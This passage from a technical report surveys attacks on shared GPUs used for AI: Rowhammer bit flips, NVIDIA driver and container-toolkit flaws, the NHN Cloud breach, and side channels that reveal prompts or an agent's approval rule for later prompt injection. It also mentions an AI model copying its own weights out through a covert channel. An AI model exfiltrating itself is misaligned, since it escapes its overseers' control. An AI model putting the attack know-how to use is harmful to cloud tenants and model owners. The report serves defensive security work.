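| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Damaged a model's accuracy | Yes, the attack stays within the GPU | No |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Read and changed all GPU and host memory | Not against the host | No |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | Read and changed all GPU and host memory, gained root | Not against the host | No |
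| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Read and changed all GPU memory, gained root | Yes | No |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Crashed the GPU, gained root | Yes, but with ECC on it needs a triple flip to gain root | Yes |

### Which GPUs are affected

All published Rowhammer flips are on GPUs with GDDR6, and GPUThor's four cards all belong to the Ampere generation. These are mainly workstation cards, though clouds also rent them out. Most large language models run on data-centre GPUs with HBM. Among GPUs with HBM, GPUHammer produced no flips on the A100 and GPUThor produced none on the A30.

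Attacks have failed on some GPUs with GDDR6 memory. GPUThor caused no flips on the A10, which Azure divides between virtual machines, the newer L4 and L40, or an RTX 4090, which uses a variant called GDDR6X. Lin and colleagues suspect that these cards have different built-in defences, but they tested only 1 GB of memory on each type of card and used patterns developed for the vulnerable cards. GPUHammer also caused no flips on the RTX 3080, and only 22 on the A6000 when the researchers repeated it, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a GPU is safe.

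HBM is not immune in principle, since Lin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers flipped bits in HBM2 chips outside a GPU. HBM3 and GDDR7 can correct errors inside the memory chip, and The Hacker News reported in 2025 that this protects the H100 and RTX 5090. Such correction would probably stop isolated flips, but Rowhammer attacks have already defeated the same kind of protection in DDR5, the current CPU memory. The Next Web reports that the GPUThor researchers found no flips on GDDR7, but their paper lists no GDDR7 card among those tested.

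The A100 and later data-centre GPUs can often confine an uncorrectable error to the program that caused it, so one tenant's attack would be less likely to crash the others. This protection would not stop a triple flip, which the hardware does not detect as an uncorrectable error. Some press reports have therefore described the A100 as vulnerable to takeover, although an attacker would first have to produce the flips.

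Lin and colleagues left MIG and vGPU out of the GPUBreach study because operators mostly use them on GPUs with HBM. MIG gives each instance its own memory controllers, so an attacker's rows should not lie next to a neighbour's. With vGPU, tenants have fixed shares of the same memory, and rows on either side of the boundary between two shares could be adjacent. No one has published a Rowhammer test of either arrangement.

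### What NVIDIA advises, and what it costs

NVIDIA published its first notice on GPU Rowhammer in July 2025, after the GPUHammer attack. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, NVIDIA advised customers to make sure that ECC was on across workstation and data-centre GPUs from Volta (2017) to Blackwell. AMD, whose graphics cards also use GDDR6, similarly wrote in *GPUHammer* that its ECC feature will repair or report flipped bits, but it was responding to the first attack and did not address triple flips. None of the five studies tested an AMD card.

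NVIDIA published its latest notice, number 5873, on 21 August 2026, four days before the GPUThor paper appeared. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing capacity for researchers, summarises the advice for its members. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but now with the IOMMU, and suggests data-centre GPUs for customers who need more assurance. It also tells operators to monitor memory errors and review which tenants share a GPU. A driver update alone does not solve the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips.

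Using both measures is much better than using either alone. On current evidence, an attacker facing both would need a triple flip in the right place, and the researchers found only one in four days of hammering. But the IOMMU protects only the host, not a tenant whose data is in the same GPU's memory as the attacker's. Neither measure prevents the crashes.

ECC can slow a GDDR6 GPU by up to 10%, and the check bits use about 6% of its memory, or roughly 3 GB on an A6000. Until 2025, operators had little security reason to accept these losses, because nobody had flipped bits on such a GPU. An occasional random error also matters little in a video game or a rendered image. These reasons probably explain why some clouds left ECC off, but they are poor reasons now that an attacker can gain full access to an unprotected A6000's memory in about a minute.

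Monitoring can reveal an attack before it succeeds, since hammering usually causes many correctable errors first. An operator could move a tenant whose GPU shows a sudden increase in these errors. However, Lin and colleagues found that the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stops increasing. The record of retired rows does not cover silent errors.

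A lasting solution needs new memory or new GPUs. Stronger error-correcting codes could correct several flips at once, but they would take up more memory and bandwidth. Newer memory standards include refresh management, which gives the chip extra time to protect rows during heavy use. They also include per-row activation counting, which would make decoys useless because the chip counts the activations of every row. Nobody has measured the overhead of such defences on a GPU. They can also create new leaks, as *Not so Refreshing* showed by using refresh management on existing GPUs as a side channel.

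## How flaws in drivers and container tools break isolation

A programming mistake in the GPU driver, or in the tools that connect containers to GPUs, can let a tenant take over the host without flipping any bits in memory. This can happen whatever memory the GPU has and whether or not error correction is on. Researchers carried out the side-channel and Rowhammer attacks on machines they owned or rented, but driver flaws have led to a real break-in, which the South Korean provider NHN Cloud disclosed in December 2026.

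### The driver as a common path

On Linux, the core of NVIDIA's driver is a set of kernel modules, which run inside the operating-system kernel that all containers on a host share. A program has to call the driver to use the GPU, so the operator must let any container that runs such a program call code with full rights over the host.

A program reaches the driver by opening a special file and sending numbered commands, for example to allocate memory or create a GPU context. Each command carries data such as sizes, addresses and references to objects the program created earlier. The driver has to check all of it, because a hostile program can send anything. NVIDIA designed the commands for its own libraries, but Quarkslab, a security company, notes that any unprivileged program can send most of them. Quarkslab's researchers found two bugs in the kernel modules and used them to read and write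 kernel memory.

A simple miscalculation in a driver can corrupt kernel memory. Suppose a command asks the driver to store 268,435,457 entries of 16 bytes each, and the driver calculates the total as a 32-bit number. The true total is 4,294,967,312 bytes, but a 32-bit number starts again from zero after 4,294,967,295, so the result is 16. The driver reserves 16 bytes and then copies in far more, overwriting whatever comes next in kernel memory. With carefully chosen data, an attacker may be able to take control of the kernel.

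Another common mistake is use-after-free, in which the driver releases a piece of memory but later uses it. If an attacker has placed data there in the meantime, the driver treats that data as its own records.

An attacker who controls the kernel controls every container on the host, as well as the GPU's page tables. MIG does not help, since containers in different instances still call the same driver. GPUBreach also reached the kernel through the driver, but it first had to corrupt GPU memory, which an attacker exploiting an ordinary driver bug does not have to do.

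### What NVIDIA fixed in 2026

NVIDIA discloses driver flaws in security bulletins, where it gives each one a public identifier (a CVE number) and a severity rating on a standard scale from 0 to 10. In January 2026, it fixed a miscalculation of the kind described above. According to eSecurity Planet's *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms*, this flaw (CVE-2025-33219, rated 7.8) was in the Linux kernel module and affected four driver branches.

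TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* counts 14 flaws in Nvidia's May bulletin. The worst was a use-after-free bug, CVE-2026-24187, rated 8.8. The research-computing consortium OSG (2026) classed the update as high severity and considered the Linux driver flaws the most relevant to its members.

The bulletin of 30 September was much longer, listing 114 flaws. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that 98 were in the display driver, including its kernel-level code and firmware. NVIDIA rated 63 of these high severity and 35 medium. The other 16 were in the vGPU software. The worst, in the Linux vGPU manager, scored 9.9, according to HardverFokusz's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026).

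The number of flaws found depends on how hard people look for them, so the rise from 14 to 114 does not show that the driver became less safe. Some affect only Windows, and some can only crash a machine. But many of the 114 were probably already in the driver in May, so even a fully updated host would have had them for months.

The vGPU flaws matter because operators often choose vGPU to avoid a shared driver. The tenants' guest drivers still send requests to the vGPU manager in the hypervisor, and a mistake in handling them can let a tenant escape the virtual machine. In one flaw from August 2025, a malicious guest could overflow a buffer in the manager and possibly run code there (GCVE, 2025). In January 2026, NVIDIA fixed another flaw that could have let a guest compromise the hypervisor. The use-after-free bug from May was in both the guest driver and the manager, as AhnLab's *NVIDIA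 Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* shows.

### Two flaws in the container toolkit

A container needs access to the GPU driver before it can use a GPU. Most operators with NVIDIA GPUs provide this access with the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which makes the driver's device files and libraries available inside the container as it starts. This requires high privileges on the host. The toolkit also handles the container image, the package of files and settings from which the container starts. In a cloud, the tenant often supplies that image. The security company Wiz found two serious flaws in how the toolkit handled images.

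In September 2024, Wiz disclosed CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. The toolkit checked a file location in the container image and used it a moment later, assuming it had not changed. A malicious image could change the location after the check, so that the toolkit mounted the host's file system in the container. The attacker could then read the host's files and take control of the host. NVIDIA released a fix that month, but researchers found a way around it, and NVIDIA released a second fix in February 2025.

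The second flaw, CVE-2025-23266 or NVIDIAScape, was in a hook, a small helper program that the toolkit runs on the host while a container starts. The hook accepted settings from the tenant's image, and one of these could make it load the attacker's code. The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* (2025) gives its severity as 9.0 and quotes NVIDIA's warning that an attacker could run code "with elevated permissions". SecurityWeek's *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking* reports that an attacker could use the flaw to take full control of the host. Wiz demonstrated it at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking competition, and earned $30,000.

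In both cases, the attacker needed only to get a container image started, so an operator who ran images from the internet was exposed even without hostile tenants. Wiz estimated that the second flaw affected more than a third of cloud environments. Many of these probably ran only their owners' containers, so the danger to co-tenants was greatest at AI services that start customers' images on shared hosts.

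NVIDIA fixed the second flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit in Kubernetes. Administrators who could not update immediately could disable the faulty hook. BeyondMachines, a security news service, reported at the time that there was no evidence of attackers using the flaw.

### The NHN Cloud breach

NHN Cloud runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju. *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the centre serves around 200 institutions and commercial clients. On 6 December 2026, NHN Cloud announced that attackers had broken in and installed malware.

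ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud's Hypervisor* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site BleepingComputer, describes how attackers used flaws in NVIDIA GPU drivers to break into containers at NHN Cloud. The company logged the first attempt on 29 November, at about 5:25 a.m. according to other accounts. It later found malware on hypervisors, and traces of communication between outside systems and some customers' virtual servers on a compromised hypervisor. It was still trying to establish when the break-in itself took place.

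NHN Cloud blocked the attackers' network addresses, isolated the machines they had used and withdrew access rights that it believed had leaked. It also switched off the API of a compromised management tool. By the morning of 7 December, customers in all regions could use the company's APIs again.

KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* points out that NHN Cloud has not named the flaw or the driver version, or explained how the attackers got from a container to the hypervisors. It is also unclear where the attackers started. NHN Cloud describes the driver flaw as the way in, but such a flaw normally helps an attacker who can already run programs on the host to get out of a container. There is no report that the attackers were customers of NHN Cloud or that any GPU was shared between tenants.

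If the attackers found credentials in a container or on its host, they could have used the compromised management tool to reach the hypervisors without breaking out of a virtual machine. This is only a guess, but it matters to operators because stricter separation between tenants would not stop an attacker who has the operator's own credentials.

It is also unclear whether NHN Cloud could have prevented the breach by updating sooner. The attempt came two months after NVIDIA's September bulletin, and ThreatRoundup says nobody has established whether the attackers used a flaw listed in it. NHN Cloud says it has since applied patches, but does not say which ones.

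Reports differ on what the attackers obtained. NHN Cloud had not confirmed any leak of personal data, but Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers used Nvidia GPU driver exploit in NHN Cloud malware hit*, reports that the company said no data was stolen. Faisal reports that the content of services on the affected servers was exposed, which the other accounts do not mention. Both claims need confirmation. Software that controls a hypervisor can usually read the memory of the virtual machines running on it, so the lack of a confirmed leak offers little reassurance.

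### What an operator still has to trust

Operators can run the driver where a flaw would do less damage, limit the commands that reach it, or patch it quickly. The table compares the main arrangements and includes vGPU because it also relies on virtual machines.

| Arrangement | Where the driver runs | Can tenants share a GPU? | What the operator still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary containers with fast patching | Host | Yes | The whole driver and the toolkit |
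| Containers with filtered driver calls | Host | Yes | The filter, and the driver code behind permitted commands |
| Virtual machines with vGPU | Each virtual machine, with a manager on the host | Yes | The hypervisor and the vGPU manager |
| Containers in light virtual machines, with passthrough | Each virtual machine | No | The hypervisor, the IOMMU and the GPU's firmware |
| One virtual machine per tenant, with passthrough | Each virtual machine | No | The hypervisor, the IOMMU and the GPU's firmware |

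With passthrough, a tenant who exploits the driver gains control only of its own virtual machine, where it is usually the administrator anyway. To reach another tenant's machine, it needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor or the hardware. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) describes such a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. Researchers read 127 GB of the host's memory from inside a virtual machine at the cloud provider DigitalOcean. The flaw affected AMD processors with nested virtualisation, a feature that lets customers run virtual machines inside their own. Operators can switch this feature off if their customers don't need it.

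A virtual machine is still a stronger boundary than a container, because a hypervisor usually handles far fewer kinds of request than a complete operating-system kernel with a GPU driver inside it. However, each tenant then occupies a whole GPU. Because the tenant controls that GPU directly, the IOMMU, signed firmware and a thorough reset between tenants also become more important.

Operators who want to keep using container tools can get much the same protection from lightweight virtual machines. Kata Containers, an open-source project, starts each Kubernetes pod in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. If the operator passes a GPU through to that virtual machine, the driver and the toolkit can run inside it. A malicious image like those Wiz built would then take over only the virtual machine it started in. Containers in the same pod still share a kernel, so a pod should never hold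 more than one tenant's work.

Filtering suits operators who want several containers to share a GPU. Google's gVisor puts a program between the container and the host's kernel. When the container sends a command to the NVIDIA driver, gVisor forwards it only if it is on a permitted list. This blocks attacks that rely on rarely used commands. It cannot block memory allocation or the other commands that every GPU program needs, so an attacker can still exploit a bug in one of those. NVIDIA also changes the commands between driver versions, so an operator may have to wait for a matching version of the filter before installing an urgent driver update.

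Fast patching requires the least hardware, but it protects tenants only from flaws that NVIDIA knows about and has fixed properly, and NVIDIA's first toolkit fix was inadequate. Patching also interrupts work, because an operator normally has to stop every program on a host's GPUs to replace the driver. An operator with spare GPUs can empty and update one host at a time. On a full cluster, each update means stopping tenants' jobs or leaving a known flaw in place for longer.

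Passthrough to separate virtual machines is the safest of these arrangements for tenants who do not trust one another. Filtering and fast patching are more reasonable for teams within one company, where a hostile program is less likely and the savings from sharing GPUs may be worth the risk. With passthrough, the operator still has to patch the hypervisor, and tenants have to patch the drivers in their own virtual machines.

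## What an attacker can take: weights, prompts or patterns of use

Attacks on shared GPUs range from those that reveal only that a neighbour is busy to those that give access to everything on the host. The table sorts them from the smallest gain for the attacker to the largest. "Shown" means that researchers or real attackers have done it, and "inferred" means that it seems plausible but nobody has demonstrated it.

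| What the attacker gets | Shown | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Timing patterns | When a neighbour launches kernels, starts a program or moves data | How much business a company's AI service does |
| Model identity | Which of 20 language models runs in another MIG instance, with an F1 score of about 94% | Recognising a proprietary model that the attacker cannot run beforehand |
| An AI agent's settings | Which of two approval rules an agent follows | That knowing the rule helps someone attack the agent |
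| Length of prompts and answers | The exact number of tokens in 97% of short answers, and whether some models refused | The topic or purpose of the request |
| Text | A model's answers, from data left in the local memory of an AMD consumer card | The same on a data-centre GPU |
| Keys | Keys copied from GPU memory after a Rowhammer attack | Keys that a planted program sends over a covert channel |
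| Full weights | A language model's weights, copied after the same Rowhammer attack | Theft of a leading company's model from a shared GPU |
| Control of the host | Root access through Rowhammer and through flaws in NVIDIA's container tools, and malware on NHN Cloud's hypervisors | Reading customers' GPU memory from those hypervisors |

### An AI agent's approval rule

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act for somebody, for example by sending messages or deleting files. Some operators use the system prompt, the hidden instructions an agent starts with, to tell it whether to ask before taking such a step. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a co-tenant can find out which rule an agent has. An attacker who knew this could pick out the agents that act without asking and try to trick them with instructions hidden in a web page or document.

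The victim in their study, published in November, was an openly available Qwen model with 30 billion weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. The choice of experts depends on everything the model has read so far, including the rule. The serving software ran each chosen expert as a separate piece of work, so the time taken varied with the choice. The attacker measured that time by timing its own kernel, as in TIMESLICE-SANDWICH.

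Fu and colleagues wrote two rules of equal length, one telling the agent to ask before acting and the other to act before asking. The attacker first ran the victim's task under each rule on the same GPU and recorded the timings. When it then measured the victim, the GPU had already processed the rule and stored it in the KV cache, so the attacker timed only the processing of the task, whose text was the same under both rules. It guessed that the victim was using the rule whose timings were closer to the victim's.

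The largest test covered 120 scenarios in six kinds of operation, such as deleting files and changing permissions. Attacker and victim shared one MIG instance on an A100. For actions that the user had not approved, Fu and colleagues identified the agent's rule with a balanced accuracy of 94%, where guessing would score 50%. Across all conditions, they were right 89% of the time on tasks where both rules led to the same decision, so an attacker can identify an agent's rule even when the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal it. They fixed their method in advance and committed to their predictions before seeing the answers, which makes the result more trustworthy than most in this field.

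However, the attack works only if the attacker knows both candidate rules, the exact task and the order of the requests, and if the victim handles one request at a time with no third tenant on the GPU. The attack is also easy to notice, because it raised the victim's median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. Measuring less often reduced the response time to 3.8 seconds, but accuracy fell to 62.5%. An observer in a neighbouring MIG instance detected nothing.

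Many production systems may not leak in this way. Fu and colleagues found that vLLM, a widely used serving program that combines the experts' work, launched the same 216 kernels in each of 360 decode steps. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because their attack observes prefill rather than decode. They also tried moving the rule out of the model and into a separate program that approves or blocks each action, which reduced accuracy from 96% to 37.5%, counting cases without an answer as errors. In the test, the program was given what each action was and whether the user had approved it, which is much harder to establish for an agent that can choose its tools freely. They did not test whether knowing the rule makes a later attack on the agent more likely to succeed.

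### Why keys fit through a covert channel and weights do not

Mohammadi and colleagues point out that a cryptographic key is short and has a fixed length, while a neural network can have billions of weights, which may leak unevenly from layer to layer. They cite one side-channel attack, BarraCUDA, that recovered weights from an NVIDIA GPU, but it worked by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions, which a cloud co-tenant cannot do.

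The fastest covert channel between MIG instances, through the last-level TLB, carried 31 kbit/s. In a day it could carry

31,000 bits per second × 86,400 seconds ÷ 8 ≈ 335 million bytes, or 335 MB.

At that rate, 100 GB of weights would take about 300 days, while a 256-bit key would take about 8 milliseconds.

A thief may not need all 100 GB. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) notes that models still work fairly well with only four bits per weight. If the original uses 16 bits, a usable copy is a quarter of the size. The table gives times for both sizes. The last row is based on *CloakLM* (2026), in which Jain, Go and Mahajan copied 48 GB directly from a GPU's memory in about 45 seconds.

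| Route | Rate | 256-bit key | 25 GB | 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory barriers between MIG instances (H100) | 1.57 kbit/s | 0.16 seconds | 4 years | 16 years |
| Last-level TLB between MIG instances (Ampere) | 31 kbit/s | 8 milliseconds | 75 days | 300 days |
| L2 cache over NVLink (P100) | 3.95 MB/s | 8 microseconds | 1.8 hours | 7 hours |
| Direct copy of GPU memory (L40S) | about 1.1 GB/s | under 1 microsecond | 23 seconds | 94 seconds |

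Of the three covert channels, only the one over NVLink is fast enough to leak a large model's weights, and a correctly programmed NVSwitch partition should block it. A victim of the two MIG channels could not have 100 GB in one place, because a tenant sharing an 80 GB GPU gets at most 40 GB. Leaking 40 GB through the TLB channel would take about four months.

All three covert channels also need a cooperating program on the victim's side, and an attacker who has planted one would normally send the weights over the internet. A covert channel is useful only if the operator blocks or closely watches outgoing traffic.

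To steal a model's full weights, an attacker needs direct access to memory or a compromised host. A Rowhammer attacker who has altered the page tables, or an intruder who controls the driver, can copy a model in minutes without help from inside the victim's software.

### Hiding the layout of the weights

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues published in June, is meant to make such a copy useless. Serving software normally stores a model's layers in order, in long unbroken stretches of physical memory, so someone with a raw copy can often work out where each layer begins and ends.

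CloakLM loads a model's layers in random order and scatters their 2 MB pages across physical memory. It can reshuffle the pages while the model runs. The model still works because its virtual addresses stay the same and only the page tables change. CloakLM also fills the idle capacity of the PCIe link with dummy transfers to slow an attacker who copies memory over the same link.

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on L40S GPUs with models of 8 to 30 billion weights. Their attacker knew the model's design and one correct answer, and tried different orders of the memory fragments until the model produced that answer. The attacker recovered up to 11 GB of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not recover even 64 MB in the same time with it. Those 64 MB make up 32 pages, which can be arranged in 32!, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, ways.

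The dummy transfers increased the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes and delayed loading by about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte. Each shuffle took around 1.5 seconds per GPU, but answers were no slower overall if the shuffles were at least 1,500 steps apart.

In a second test, Jain and colleagues used software to simulate an attacker's device listening to the PCIe link while a small image classifier was loading. The stolen copy was about 90% accurate without CloakLM and about 50% accurate with it, no better than guessing between the two classes.

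CloakLM's serious weakness is that it shuffles the weights without encrypting them, and the page tables record where every piece went. Those tables are also in GPU memory, so a complete copy of the memory should contain the information needed to undo the shuffle. The attacker in the tests did not use that information. Jain and colleagues exclude attackers who can read the page tables or control the host, and say they aim to make theft harder rather than prevent it. Their exclusions cover the two most likely thieves, the Rowhammer attacker and the intruder on the host. CloakLM is more useful against someone who captures only part of the data, for example by tapping the PCIe link.

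The 45-second figure is good evidence of how fast someone who controls a driver can copy GPU memory, but not that a neighbouring tenant can get that control. Jain and colleagues credit the copying method to earlier work that they call TunnelS, and say that a host with no part in serving the model could use it with a modified driver. The name seems to refer to *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, but the attack in that study was the slow TLB channel.

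### Small models and the largest models

A small model running on a fraction of a GPU shares the chip with other tenants, so nearly every attack described so far could affect it. The largest models fill whole servers, and Jain and colleagues note that large-scale serving usually runs on dedicated machines. These models share mainly the fabric, the operator's host software and the control plane (the management systems that assign and configure the hardware).

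| Attack | Small model on part of a GPU | Model that fills whole servers |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of turns, TLBs, barriers or page moves | Relevant | No co-tenant on the GPU to do the timing |
| Leftover data | Relevant at every switch between tenants | Relevant when a server changes hands |
| Rowhammer | Relevant on vulnerable GDDR6 cards | Only if hostile code already runs on the model's GPUs |
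| Driver and container flaws | Relevant, any co-tenant can try them | Only if hostile code reaches the host |
| Leaks over NVLink | Relevant if the GPU has links to other tenants | Relevant if partitions are wrong |
| Takeover of Fabric Manager, a management controller or the hypervisor | Relevant | Relevant, and the most direct route to the weights |

Dedicated servers do not separate a service's own users from one another. Fu and colleagues describe an earlier attack called Early Bird, in which an ordinary user recovered parts of a service's confidential system prompt. The attack worked because the service answered faster when its cache already held the same text from somebody else's request. Renting more hardware would not prevent this, because the users share the cache in the serving software.

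### Security levels for model weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts, many of them from AI companies and national security agencies, and defined five security levels for model weights. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What it asks of shared hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary cloud servers are acceptable |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Ordinary cloud servers are acceptable if the weights are encrypted in storage and transit |
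| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | No machine shared with other organisations |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | At least a separate room, hardware limits on outgoing data, and confidential computing where available |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network or special tamper-proof hardware, plus measures against side channels such as added noise |

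The important boundary for shared GPUs is between SL2 and SL3. A company falls short of SL3 if it serves its model from a MIG instance beside another company's work, however well MIG isolates the two, or if it rents a whole GPU in a server where other customers rent the rest. RAND offers the levels as benchmarks rather than rules, and it judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

At SL4, RAND suggests that the data leaving a protected system in a year should not exceed about 5% of the size of the weights, or 5 GB for a 100 GB model. The TLB channel would need 300 days to copy the whole model, but it could still carry 122 GB in a year, 24 times the limit. A capacity limit on the network cable would not restrict this channel, since the data would leave through the neighbour's instance. This is a good reason for SL4 to keep other organisations' work off the machine altogether. The experts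 disagreed strongly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

A separate non-profit group, the SL5 Task Force, has begun turning the top level into detailed requirements. Its March draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), proposes keeping weights in enclaves that each occupy a single building. Hardware would cap outgoing data, and the GPUs would run only approved, signed code, which would rule out co-tenants. The GPUs would also encrypt their NVLink traffic and block the host from accessing sensitive memory, even at its administrator's request. According to the draft, current GPUs don't meet these requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell, for example, GPU memory isolation still depends on the CPU.

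The draft also treats an AI model as a kind of insider if it tries to copy itself out. Such a model could be the cooperating program that a covert channel needs, particularly if it can write and run code on the machine that holds its weights.

In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* added a separate set of five levels for the methods and know-how behind AI systems. Unlike weights, these are not protected by their size. RAND notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. A 10 kB description of a training method would pass through the TLB channel in less than three seconds.

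### How much side channels matter

An attacker who wants a company's model weights has easier options than renting a share of the GPU it uses. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, and side channels are one of them. The experts it interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but they differed widely on side channels. Many people consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through a side channel.

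Ordinary mistakes and stolen credentials also yield far more at once than side channels do. In 2022, intruders breached the login provider Okta and gained access to 366 companies, according to RAND. In 2023, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data, including passwords and keys. Sending that much through the TLB channel would take about 310 years. A side-channel attacker also first has to get onto the same GPU as the victim. No public report describes such an attack on a real customer. The intruders at NHN Cloud used driver flaws instead.

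This argument is convincing for the weights of large models but much weaker for anything small. A hospital that runs an open model on a rented MIG instance has no secret weights, but it does have patients' questions, and researchers have shown that a neighbour can measure the length of a model's answers. Keys are small too, and RAND warns that a side channel could reveal one that decrypts the weights. It cites attacks on CPUs that recovered keys, including one carried out from outside the room with equipment costing $3,000. None of the attacks on time-sliced GPUs or MIG instances has recovered a key, so the concern is reasonable but has not been demonstrated on shared GPUs.

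The lack of known incidents is also weak evidence of safety. An attacker who only times their own memory reads leaves almost nothing in the victim's logs, so a successful attack could easily go unnoticed. RAND stresses that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for gaps elsewhere. Better passwords, for example, do not stop another tenant from timing a shared GPU.

Operators should first secure credentials, guard against insiders and patch drivers, because a failure in any of these can expose weights, prompts and keys together. Side channels are the next priority for tenants whose prompts or patterns of use are sensitive, and the most reliable protection for them is a GPU they don't share with other tenants. A company with a very large model usually has dedicated GPUs already, and would gain more from securing the accounts and management systems that control its servers.

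## Confidential computing on GPUs: protection, gaps and cost

Confidential computing is meant to protect a tenant's work even from the operator's administrators and from an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor, as at NHN Cloud. The work runs in hardware-protected areas of the CPU and GPU. The operator still starts the virtual machine and can switch it off, but should not be able to read or change what runs inside.

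### A confidential session, step by step

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper GPUs. It is meant to let a hospital, for example, run a language model on a rented H100 without the cloud provider seeing patients' questions. It needs a CPU with a matching feature, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, list the main steps. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the detail by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's driver and an H100.

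The operator first sets the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. As the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. A firewall then blocks the host from the protected part of GPU memory and from most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tried to read about 4.2 million positions in the register space. In normal mode, 7.9% of them returned a value other than zero or an error. In confidential mode, only 1,042 (0.02%) did, but NVIDIA has not published what most of them control.

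Next, the operator starts a confidential virtual machine. The CPU encrypts this machine's memory with a key the hypervisor does not have. The hypervisor passes the GPU through to the virtual machine, where the tenant's own driver takes control of it.

The driver and the GPU now need a shared secret, although the operator can read everything they send each other. They use a Diffie–Hellman key exchange. In a toy version, both sides publicly agree on the numbers 23 and 5. The driver secretly picks 6 and sends 5⁶ mod 23 = 8 (the remainder after dividing 5⁶ by 23). The GPU secretly picks 15 and sends 5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19. Each then raises the number it received to its own secret power:

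19⁶ mod 23 = 2 and 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2.

Both sides compute the same secret, 2, without sending it. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19, but could not work out the secret from these values if the numbers were realistically large. The driver and GPU use their shared secret to derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic, with 44 keys in all on an H100.

A key exchange does not prove what is at the other end, so the tenant also needs attestation, which is signed evidence of what the hardware is and which software and settings it runs. NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each GPU during manufacture. The GPU uses this key to certify a second key, then uses the second key to sign a report of 64 measurements, each a cryptographic fingerprint of firmware or a setting. A verification program in the virtual machine checks that the GPU's certificates lead back to NVIDIA and are still valid, then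 compares the measurements with NVIDIA's list of permitted values.

The tenant needs similar evidence from the CPU about the virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes a service that checks both. A model's owner can keep the weights encrypted and release the decryption key only if the checks succeed.

The hospital can now send a prompt. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's encrypted memory, so the data passes through a staging buffer in ordinary host memory, which the operator can read. The driver encrypts the prompt, adds a tag that reveals any change, and puts the result in the buffer. The GPU fetches it, checks the tag and decrypts the prompt into its protected memory. Both sides also keep a count of messages, which changes the encryption each time. The same prompt sent twice therefore looks different to the operator, and the GPU rejects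 any old message the operator resends.

The prompt, the weights and the KV cache are not encrypted in the H100's memory. The firewall blocks the host from accessing this memory, which sits in the same package as the GPU, where its wiring is very hard to reach. The RTX Pro 6000 has external memory chips, so it encrypts the data it sends to them, according to NVIDIA (2025).

When the session ends, the GPU deletes its keys and wipes its memory before the host regains access. In an ordinary handover, the next tenant has to rely on the operator to make sure the memory has been cleared.

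### What the operator can still see

Encryption hides the contents of a transfer, but not when it happens or roughly how large it is. An operator can see when the hospital's virtual machine is busy and how much data it exchanges with the GPU. If the service sends its answers one token at a time, the operator could probably also estimate their length from the network traffic.

Gu and colleagues looked for more specific leaks on the path between the virtual machine and the GPU, and found the following:

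| Traffic | What the operator can see or change |
|---|---|
| The driver's commands to the GPU's management processor | Message headers and positions in the queue, which the operator could alter to repeat, reorder or drop commands |
| Memory transfers handled by that processor | The approximate size of larger transfers, from the time they take |
| Reports of memory faults | When a fault occurs |
| Memory that the CPU and GPU share automatically | Some queue positions and completion signals |
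| Clearing of freed memory | The clearing commands, and completion signals that the operator could falsify |
| Weights, prompts and kernels sent by CUDA programs | Unknown, because the CUDA software is closed |

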